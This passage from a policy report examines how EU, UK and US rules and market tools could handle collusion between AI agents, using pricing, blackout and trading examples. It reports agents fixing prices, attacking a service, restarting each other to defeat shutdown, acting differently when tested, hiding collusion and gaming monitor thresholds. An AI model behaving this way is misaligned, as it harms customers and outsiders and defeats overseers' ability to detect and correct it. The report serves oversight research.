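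Competition law is even harder to apply to harm that involves no collusion. A generator that can demand 750 for its power on a hot afternoon acts alone, so there is no agreement. EU and UK law also prohibit the abuse of a dominant position, but each generator in the earlier example owns only a fifth of the capacity, and authorities seldom regard a firm with less than 40% of a market as dominant. Agents that share a model and fail together need not be competitors. The agents that swamped Anthropic's job queue had not set a price or reached an understanding.

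## What AI laws require of developers and deployers

AI laws could address harm that competition law misses, because they can require precautions in advance and do not depend on an agreement between firms. But most of their duties apply to a single model or system, while collusion involves at least two agents.

### Duties on the largest models

The EU's AI Act makes the providers of the most capable general-purpose models responsible for controlling systemic risk. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A language model's provider is its developer, whereas the provider of a pricing tool built on another company's model is usually the company that sells the tool. A shop that uses the tool is a deployer.

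The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that the rules would affect only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold.

Under Article 55, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the European Commission (2025) published in July. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

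The Code lists a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. The list also includes a model's tendency towards conflict or miscoordination with other AI systems, and interactions between AI systems in general. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of such interactions.

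However, the Code treats collusion as a possible cause of a systemic risk, not as a systemic risk itself. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Collusion against operators fits this list fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count as cyber offence, and agents that helped each other avoid shutdown would come under loss of control. A price cartel fits none of the four, so a developer would have to add it, perhaps as a threat to "economic security" or to critical infrastructure, which the Code gives as examples of further risks.

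A developer would also have a reasonable excuse for not adding collusion. The Act's definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even simple Q-learning programs learned to collude on prices. The excuse is weaker for hidden messages and coordinated attacks, which probably become more likely as models improve.

The Code's rules on testing leave similar room for interpretation. A developer must test its model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have, which under the Code include other AI systems. A developer that sells its model for use in pricing agents could therefore hardly justify testing it only in isolation. But the standards for these tests do not explicitly require tests with several agents.

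A model can also skip testing by outside experts if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, it must score no higher than that model on simple benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different risk. Low scores are poor evidence that a model won't collude, since even the cheapest Claude and Gemini models kept prices high in Lee's markets.

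### What applies in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, inspecting models or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them just before they were due to start, the law firm Cooley reports. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the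 technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For now, the Act is therefore much stricter for a few developers than for the many firms that deploy agents.

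This will change little for pricing agents in 2027, because the Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of electricity, but not ordinary pricing. A shop that lets an agent set its prices will still have almost no duties under the Act concerning how that agent behaves towards a rival's agent.

### A blackout caused by three firms

A hypothetical blackout shows how the Act's incident-reporting rules would work. Three electricity aggregators can each supply 40 megawatts of reserve power. Their AI agents, each built by a different company, collude to raise the price by offering only 25 megawatts each. When a power station fails, the grid operator needs 100 megawatts but has only 75, and part of a city loses power for six hours.

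Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. So each of the three companies must first determine whether its agent is high-risk. An agent that only bids in an auction may not count as a safety component of the grid, even if the grid depends on its bids. If it does not, nobody has to report an incident under Article 73.

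If the agents do count as high-risk, the companies have to decide whether the blackout was a serious incident. Disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies only if it is serious and irreversible, and a company could argue that a six-hour blackout is reversible. It would still have to report the blackout if it killed someone or seriously damaged property.

The third step is to establish the causal link. If one aggregator had offered its full capacity, the operator would have had

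40 + 25 + 25 = 90 megawatts,

which is still 10 too few. Each company can therefore truthfully say that the blackout would have happened even if its own agent had behaved perfectly. Had the agents offered 30 megawatts each, any one of them could have prevented the blackout, and this defence would fail. So the more power the agents withhold together, the easier it becomes for each company to deny that its system was the cause.

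*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. The law's wording on causation is better than the paper suggests. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers a system that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and the draft, which the European Commission (2025) opened for comment in September 2025, quotes that definition. Three agents that cause a blackout together can each lead to it indirectly, so the defence above should probably fail.

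The criticism is much more convincing about what each party knows. Each company can see that its own agent held back 15 megawatts, which looks like an ordinary commercial decision. It cannot see the other agents' records, and its deadline only starts when it learns of the incident. Only the grid operator sees all three offers, but it did not provide any of the agents. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point out that the draft gives outsiders no structured way to report. Even if all three companies reported, the national authority would receive three forms about three systems, and someone there would have to notice the connection.

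Developers have a separate duty to report incidents under Article 55, and the Code is better designed here. They report to the AI Office, so one body could compare accounts from several developers. They must also describe the chain of events, analyse the cause and give outsiders a way to report incidents. If all three aggregators had used the same model, its developer might be the first to see the pattern.

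*EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, gives the shorter deadlines under Article 73. The table compares them with the deadlines in the Code.

| Harm | Providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) | Developers of the largest models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed separately | 5 days |
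| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Overcharged customers | Not listed | Not listed |

For most collusion, the last row matters more than the assumption of a single system. Fernández Ashman and colleagues use German petrol prices as an example of an incident with no single culprit. But overcharging would not be reportable even if one program had caused all of it. The list of harms, as summarised in the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, does not include overcharging, and treating it as "damage to property" would require a very broad reading of that phrase. Because the list is part of the Act itself, better guidelines could not add to it.

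Their point about single events also applies to slow harm. If three sellers' agents each raise their prices by 1% a month, customers pay 27% more after two years, but no incident took place on any particular day.

Sudden and visible harm is easier to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

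Reed and colleagues trace such difficulties to an assumption behind most regulation, that whoever is responsible for a risk both knows about it and can control it. In the blackout, the grid operator knows about the risk but the aggregators control it. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also assign duties to others in the supply chain according to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. This would help if a developer knew that its model tended to withhold power, but less if three developers' models did so only when they interacted with each other, because nobody would know in advance.

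### Sorting agents by who controls them

Singapore and Australia have published guidance on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026 and updated it in May to cover multi-agent systems. The Australian report, by Reid and colleagues, followed in August.

Reid and colleagues list Singapore's framework among guidance for firms that want to govern single agents well. They treat good governance of single agents as the foundation for their own work, which asks who is able to act when agents interact. Both documents include some of the same tools, such as taint tracing, which labels each piece of data with its origin so that investigators can follow a bad instruction from agent to agent. Neither document is legally binding, and the Australian one makes no policy recommendations.

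Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who controls the agents | Example | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | A coding agent and its reviewer in one company | Hold that organisation responsible and inspect all its records |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under common rules | Sellers' agents on one marketplace | Set requirements for whoever runs the marketplace |
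| Open environments | Nobody | Agents that meet on the open internet | Regulate the deployers it can identify |

The last column is an inference from their analysis, since they wrote mainly for firms.

Under singular governance, one organisation can inspect, change or stop every agent, but the agents can still fail together. In one public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The remaining agents concluded that the list had been damaged and kept trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A firm can reduce such errors by making agents pass on information in fixed formats, using different models, or saving earlier states it can return to. A regulator has the easiest task here because one firm holds all the evidence. The OpenAI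 agents that attacked Hugging Face were also under singular governance, which shows that a firm can have full control over its agents and fail to use it.

Under federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact under rules they have all accepted. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because they share a framework. The operator of a marketplace can watch for prices that change in step and pause trading when they do. It can also run honeypot tests, in which it tells agents nobody is monitoring them and checks whether their behaviour changes. A regulator could make such measures a condition of running a marketplace, and would then have to supervise one operator instead of thousands of sellers.

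Two problems remain with this approach. First, a marketplace may not want to find collusion, because collusion can raise its commissions. If it takes a 10% commission in the two-seller game, it earns 200 per round at the collusive price of 20 and 100 at the competitive price of 10. Second, some of the monitoring depends on rivals sharing data. If the sellers could see one another's data, the monitoring system would become a hub for collusion like the one that hotel guests allege in Atlantic City, so the data should go only to the marketplace's monitors or to a supervisor.

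In open environments, agents deal with strangers and there are no common rules. Two petrol stations whose agents only read each other's public prices seem to belong here, since neither has joined a shared framework. Reid and colleagues, however, discuss price collusion mainly under the federated tier. A deployer can restrict what its agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs registers and reputation systems that hardly exist yet.

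Agents in this tier can also pretend to be several parties at once, which Reid and colleagues call a Sybil attack. A single seller could pose as four competitors, and a regulator that counted them would think the market was competitive. Until the regulator can establish who is behind each agent, it can do little more than regulate the deployers it already knows.

### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main proposals for regulating advanced AI in the US Congress had become law by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. They differ in how much they would require of developers.

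The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In principle, the regulator could ask how a model behaves alongside others before approving it, but it could test the model only against those that existed at the time, not against one that a rival released months later. Withdrawing approval later would also be difficult if each model was safe on its own and the harm came from their combination.

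The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering harm between models. It would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms third parties. In the blackout example, households that had never dealt with the aggregators could perhaps sue all three developers. Each developer would raise the same defence as before, that the blackout would have happened without its model. Whether that defence succeeded would depend on how courts treated harm with several causes. A price that agents kept high by watching each other might not count as a harmful action.

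The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages, but from inside one company they would not see its model colluding with a rival's in a market. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. So none of the three bills is clearly aimed at harm that arises only when models interact.

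### Testing models singly or together

Laws that regulate one model at a time would be enough if making each model safe also made groups of them safe. People who study agents disagree about whether it does.

The case for testing and training each model rests partly on Vending-Bench Arena, where Anthropic removed some training and its next model formed fewer cartels. There is also a theoretical argument for it. One important seller that always undercuts is enough to break a cartel. Suppose a developer with 28% of the market trained its model to compete whatever its rivals did, and sellers chose their models independently. At least one seller would then be using this model in

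1 − 0.72⁴ ≈ 73%

of markets with four sellers. One careful developer could protect many customers who never used its model. This requires a model that competes actively. A model that refused to join a cartel but copied the others' prices would protect nobody.

The argument is weaker for the harms that might be systemic. In the blackout example, the grid would still be 10 megawatts short if one aggregator offered all its power, so two would have to do so to prevent the blackout. A cartel that overcharges fails if one important seller defects, but a shortage or an attack can succeed as long as enough agents take part.

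On the other side, Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. One example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and then gave these to other Claude agents, none of which saw the whole plan. People directed this campaign, so it was not collusion between agents, but it shows how checking each agent can miss what the group does. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitoring agents one at a time fails against such methods.

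A group can also lack a safety property that all its members have. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond proved this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. For example, two agents might each accept being shut down but also have the job of restarting any program that stops. If an operator shut down one agent, the other would restart it. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this problem.

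Pricing experiments suggest something similar about collusion. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini sellers together captured more of the possible gain than either did among its own copies, while sellers running models from four different developers captured almost none. Averaging each model's results among its own copies would not have predicted either outcome, although the evidence for any one combination is weak.

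Training also has side effects that appear only in groups. According to Anderson, training agents to cooperate makes them more likely to defer to a group that is misbehaving, while training them to compete can make them exploitative. Using another model to penalise collusion during training may not solve this, because agents that still benefit from colluding have a reason to hide it. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, which developers seldom do.

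The evidence favours testing models together, but training them individually may still be useful. A developer can change only its own model, so any improvement has to come from training that model. The developer then has to observe the model alongside other models to find out whether the training worked.

Developers publish very little of this kind of testing. Anderson found in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was almost the only test with several agents in system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. The exception was Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which included some basic tests of what its agents could do as a team. Such tests measure a team's capability, which can be high or low whether or not the team is inclined to collude.

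Testing every combination is not realistic. Twelve models can form 1,365 different groups of four sellers, including groups with several copies of one model. At 20 runs per group, as in Lee's study, testing them all would take 27,300 simulated markets, and a thirteenth model would add 455 groups. If each seller could also use either of two sets of instructions, the twelve models alone would form 17,550 groups. Fish and colleagues found that such a difference in wording could determine how high prices went.

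A developer could still test a sample of likely combinations before each release, since it can pay to use its rivals' models like any other customer. However, it does not have access to the instructions and data that deployers add, so some testing has to take place where the deployed agents interact.

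## Supervising the whole system of agents

Financial regulators already deal with harm that no single firm causes. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, as well as each firm in it. For example, a regulator can make all banks hold more capital during a lending boom, even if each bank's own loans look sound. Supervising AI agents this way would mean watching all the agents that meet in a market, whoever developed or deployed them. Reed and colleagues note that today's macroprudential tools focus on failures by people, not on failures that emerge between agents.

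Six instruments could help, and they answer different premises of the argument that agent collusion is systemic.

| Instrument | Who would run it | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Financial supervisors | Collusion arises in many places at once; outsiders suffer |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges and other market operators | Outsiders suffer |
| Limits on dependence on one model | The supervisor of each sector | Collusion arises in many places at once |
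| Agent identifiers and activity logs | Marketplaces, to a regulator's standard | No single party can prevent the harm |
| Shared incident data | A supervisor | Collusion arises in many places at once; no single party can prevent the harm |
| Market rules with automatic penalties | Marketplaces or regulators | Agents collude without instruction |

Exchanges already use circuit breakers, and central banks have begun to prepare stress tests that involve AI. The rest are mostly proposals and experiments.

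### Stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank would survive the same hypothetical recession. A system-wide test also examines how each firm would respond, and what would happen if they all responded at once. Suppose ten funds let agents manage their shares, and every £1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%. When prices fall by 4%, each agent sells £1 billion. An agent tested alone adds half a percentage point to the fall, which looks harmless, but the ten together add five points, more than the original shock. The agents then have to respond to this further fall as well.

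A supervisor could observe agents directly rather than rely on managers' predictions. It could run copies of them in a simulated market, with the instructions and data their deployers give them. If the simulation also included lenders or payment firms, it could show whether problems in the market spread to anyone outside it.

A test for collusion would have to run longer, because a sudden shock shows whether agents sell together but not whether they have learned to hold back from competing. A supervisor would let the agents trade for many rounds and then force one of them to compete harder, as Dou and colleagues did with their trading programs.

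Agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did in one simulation. Test results also go out of date when a developer updates the model, which may happen several times between tests.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests that would prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. It also criticised both for a "wait and see" approach, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

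The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, rejected that description in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead analyse a range of AI scenarios, add AI to its cyber and operational tests, and work with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents herd. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

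In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched such a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a project summary, describes a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simple rule-based ones, look for what makes them behave alike, and test interventions. The listed aims do not include collusion, although researchers could use the same market to look for it.

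Seers (2026) reports that by the end of that month the Bank saw potential gaps in existing frameworks, after years of insisting that they were sufficient. In a speech in Portugal, Breeden said that these frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as asking whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

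The Bank has since moved faster on cyber attacks than on trading. Its 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI, mainly sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank was also considering turmoil caused by AI for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The committee has so far won part of what it asked for, but not a test of how trading agents affect one another.

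Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 in August that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). The board has concentrated on individual firms. It has drawn up 12 practices for responsible adoption, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank could follow practices like these and still have agents that sell at the same moment as every other bank's. The Bank of England's financial policy committee accepts that trouble could arise even if each system does what its operator intended.

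There is some reason to move slowly. In a survey published in October 2026, 80% of responding financial firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy. However, the survey did not measure how much money the agents handle, and a few large traders could matter more than hundreds of small ones. System-wide exercises also take a long time. The current one, on private markets, will not end until 2027, so a test that began once autonomous trading was common might report too late.

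### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Circuit breakers like the one that paused trading in the flash crash don't require anyone to identify who caused a price movement, and they give people time to step in. Breeden, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, suggested that a similar safeguard, or a kill switch, might be needed to halt trading across the whole market when AI models malfunction.

A circuit breaker might interrupt the kind of bubble and reversal that planning programs produced in simulations, but most collusion would not trigger it, because collusive prices tend to be stable. In the earlier example, the colluding speculators moved the price to 107, while competition would have moved it to 108. A limit on price movements could even prolong the harm. If two sellers in the pricing game stopped colluding, but a rule kept prices from falling more than 5% a day, the price would take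 14 days to drop from 20 to 10.

Kill switches stop the agents instead of the market. Idowu and colleagues want people to be able to suspend particular agents, or freeze the whole system, when monitoring suggests that collusion has spread. But switching off a model stops all the agents that run on it, including those doing useful work. If agents on one model were supplying 40% of a grid's reserve power, turning them off could cause the blackout the operator was trying to prevent. Each deployer would need a fallback, such as a simple program that keeps the agent's last offer open.

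The Bank is also considering what it calls enhanced recovery, which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Customers would then have a substitute, which makes harm much less likely to become systemic, although agents could still collude or fail.

### Knowing which agent did what

Switching off every agent that runs on a faulty model requires knowing which agents use it. An agent identifier would link each agent to its deployer, its model and version, and the user it acts for. Banks already face this problem with customers' shopping and payment agents. According to Business Quarter, banks will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Business Quarter also reports that some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

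An activity log would record what each identified agent did. Idowu and colleagues would include the messages agents exchange, actions such as bids and prices, and whatever agents read from or write to memory. In the blackout example, such logs would show that three aggregators' agents had each held back 15 megawatts. They would also show whether the agents had exchanged messages beforehand and whether the agents ran on the same model.

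But even a complete log may not show which agent was responsible. If two agents each keep a price at 20 because the other does, the log may show that neither started it. Idowu and colleagues add that it is extremely hard to tell which part of a model, or which episode in its training, produced a collusive outcome, and they worry about punishing deployers for behaviour the deployers did not program. A regulator may not have to solve this, because it could take away the extra profit from each deployer without deciding whose agent was to blame, much as a shop has to return an accidental overpayment.

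Identities can also change. If a marketplace bans Model A, the developer might release a Model A.1 with 1% of its parameters altered and a clean record. The threat of exclusion does little to deter collusion if a new identity is easy to get. A marketplace could attach the record to the deployer instead, but then a deployer that had really fixed its agent would still carry the old agent's record. Another option is to require a deposit that the deployer loses if its agent colludes.

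Firms would probably keep poor logs if logging were voluntary. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors closely has to act on what it finds. If only careful firms keep full records, investigators will have more evidence against them than against careless firms. Logging would therefore have to be compulsory, at least in markets where a failure would affect outsiders.

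Some patterns appear only in the combined records of several firms. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a four-layer system for finance. Small modules beside each model block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and each firm combines the reports from its own models. Regulators run agents that search anonymised data from many firms for collusive or destabilising patterns, and independent auditors check the results. In the blackout case, the regulator's layer would show 45 megawatts missing across the market, whereas each company would see only its own 15.

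One weakness of the proposal is that anonymised data can show that something is wrong but not whom to investigate, so the supervisor would need a lawful way to recover the names. Another is that a supervisor's agent could share a blind spot with the agents it watches if they all ran on the same model. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and decentralised monitors partly because financial firms depend on so few vendors.

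Searching for collusion in millions of prices will also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 markets contain colluding agents, and a statistical screen catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest markets. It will flag 90 colluding markets and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be right. A regulator could use the screen to choose which markets to investigate, but would need more evidence to fine anyone.

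### An experiment with enforced rules

If collusion is unprofitable for agents, a marketplace may not have to understand why they collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this idea in *Institutional AI* (2026), using the two-product market that GPT agents had divided between them in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The firms again chose quantities without exchanging messages and saw the results of up to 30 past rounds. Their only stated objective was long-run profit.

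Some firms played without rules. Others received a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. A third group played under rules with automatic penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of models. Three pairings matched GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with a copy of itself, and the other three matched two different models from this group.

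The penalties follow a governance graph, a published diagram of every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as active. If a monitoring program finds signs of collusion in the public market data, the firm receives a warning, then fines, and as a last resort a suspension that stops all its production for a few rounds. Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that improves its behaviour for two rounds receives a credit that lowers its next fine by one level, and penalised firms can return to active status.

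The monitoring program uses fixed thresholds, not a language model. It looks for firms that change their output in step, firms whose output hardly differs for several rounds, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise in one product. A second program checks that the graph permits a penalty before applying it, and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. Every round, both firms receive a notice with their own status, advice on improving it and the other firm's status. The programs change a firm's reward but never its decision.

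To deter collusion, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the extra profit:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

In the earlier example of two firms and two products, dividing the market raised each firm's profit per round from 722 to 900, a gain of 178. A fine of 35% takes 315 of the 900, so it would cancel the gain only if the firms were caught about 56% of the time. With a fine of 100%, catching them 20% of the time would be enough.

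The researchers scored each run by how far the market differed from ordinary competition on two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. In the example, competing firms would make 23.3 and 13.3 units, or 64% and 36%, which gives

0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54.

If one firm made everything, concentration would be 1, or 86% above the competitive level. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It would be 0.27 under competition and 1 if the firm made only one product. Any excess over the competitive level counted as at least mild collusion. A run counted as severe if concentration was more than 80% above its competitive level, if specialisation was more than 150% above its own, or if both passed somewhat lower thresholds.

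| Score | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2: moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3: strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4: severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforced rules cut severe collusion from half the runs to about one in eighteen, and the average score fell in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

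The programs often had to warn or fine firms rather than rely on deterrence alone. They issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty or warning. They suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. A real marketplace would therefore need to be willing to fine its own sellers often, even though its commissions might depend on them.

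The reason the firms changed is less clear. The notices told them to diversify, and the scoring then measured whether they had. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but it came without feedback every round. Separating the effect of the fines from that of the feedback would require another set of runs with the notices but no fines. Because the penalties and the scores used the same measures, a firm that learned to avoid the detector would also score well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

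A more serious problem with calling the result a reduction in collusion is that the firms may not have been colluding even without rules. The demand and costs in Lin's version imply that two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round. Without rules, the firms earned 79,829 per run, which is what competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. One published notice comes from round 25, so that run lasted at least 25 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as Lin's did, the firms earned little more than half of what competing firms would have.

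This is possible because firms can divide a market and still produce too much. Lin's firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price would then be

100 − 85/2 = 57.5,

compared with 63.3 under competition, so customers would pay less even though the market would count as severely collusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced rules change what agents do, but weak evidence that they protect customers. A stronger test would score prices as well as market shares.

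A game with two firms also leaves out much of what makes enforcement hard. No new seller can enter, the firms cannot make secret agreements, and the monitoring program has access to all their output. With more sellers, some might collude while others compete, and a market-wide average could hide the collusion.

### Which anti-cartel tools work on agents

Idowu and colleagues compare five measures against human cartels with possible versions for AI agents: penalties, rewards for reporting, monitoring, market design and governance. Penalties seem to transfer well when agents learn from rewards, and they don't have to rely on fear of prison. They describe a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms learned to collude until the researchers penalised prices above the market average. Large penalties almost eliminated collusion. A marketplace could also take away an agent's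 message channel or memory, restrict it to low-value trades or ban it.

Statistical monitoring can also be applied to AI agents, because it examines conduct instead of motives. Electricity regulators already search bids for signs that companies are withholding capacity together. Some screens for rigged public contracts also work when only a few of the bidders collude, or in a country other than the one they were developed in. Agents usually leave more complete records than people do, but they may learn to add random variation or take turns so that their behaviour no longer matches the patterns that screens look for.

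Leniency for whoever confesses first is harder to apply to AI agents, but a marketplace could spare the first agent that hands over its logs from penalties, or pay agents to report others. Idowu and colleagues also suggest using some agents to watch the market without trading, and others to disturb it and see whether suspected cooperation continues.

In one version, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, a marketplace protects the first seller that cuts its price. In the two-seller game with a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting earns nearly 1,000 once, and keeping to the high price is worth 5,000. Suppose the marketplace guarantees the first seller to cut its price a profit of g per round for as long as its rival retaliates. Cutting then pays if

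1,000 + 9g ≥ 5,000, which means g ≥ 444.

A guarantee of 445 would tempt both sellers to cut their prices first. In theory, the price would immediately fall to 10 and the marketplace would never have to pay. In practice, a program that learns by trial and error may have to receive the money before it responds to the guarantee, and two sellers could agree to stage a price war and share the payment. The guarantee would also do little where prices stay high because of inertia rather than fear of a price war.

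Reporting has similar problems. An agent could accuse an innocent competitor to get it suspended, so someone would have to check each report against the logs. An agent can report a message that proposes a price floor, but one that has only learned that high prices are profitable may have nothing it could recognise as collusion. None of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that found one another alerted OpenAI, so even explicit collusion may go unreported. Leniency will probably work better on the people who build and run agents than on the agents themselves.

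Market design may be the most useful tool, because it can make collusion harder without anyone having to detect it. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the others before they notice. New competitors can also disrupt a cartel, as happened in French mobile telecoms. The three existing operators had avoided offering cheap plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. A marketplace for agents could make it easy for new sellers to join, or regularly change which agents interact.

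Some existing governance tools can be applied to AI agents. Firms can deny the team that trains an agent to make a profit access to the settings that detect collusion, and they can test agents in simulations and small trials before wider use. Signed declarations of honest bidding are less promising. They help prosecutors because a person who lies in one commits a separate offence, but the experiment with a written ban suggests that agents may ignore a rule with no consequences.

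All these tools depend on telling harmful cooperation from useful cooperation, and a fixed rule can easily get this wrong. Take two honest firms that compete to sell a product, one with costs of 40 per unit and the other with costs of 60. If the price is again 100 minus the total quantity, they will make 26.7 and 6.7 units, and concentration will be

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Under the *Institutional AI* rules, a firm can recover its good standing only once concentration is 0.65 or lower. These two firms could reach that only if the less efficient one produced more or the more efficient one produced less. A regulator would have to set the threshold separately for each market, which requires knowing the firms' costs, as a court would need to do to order a competitive price.

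### Logs that help the colluders

Publishing what sellers do can make collusion easier. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped buyers would compare them and push prices down. Within a year, average prices rose by 15% to 20%. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that rising demand and a shortage of capacity explained little of the increase. They concluded that publication had weakened competition, because rivals could now see and respond to discounts that a company could previously give a customer in secret.

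Public logs of agents' activity would carry the same risk, and agents could read them much faster than Danish concrete companies read official price lists. In a case settled in 2016, the European Commission had shipping companies stop announcing price rises that they had not committed to, because the announcements let each company signal its intentions to the others.

Delaying publication helps less than one might expect. In the pricing game, if rivals take k rounds to notice a price cut, the cheat can take the whole market for k rounds. The condition for n sellers to keep the price high becomes

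δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

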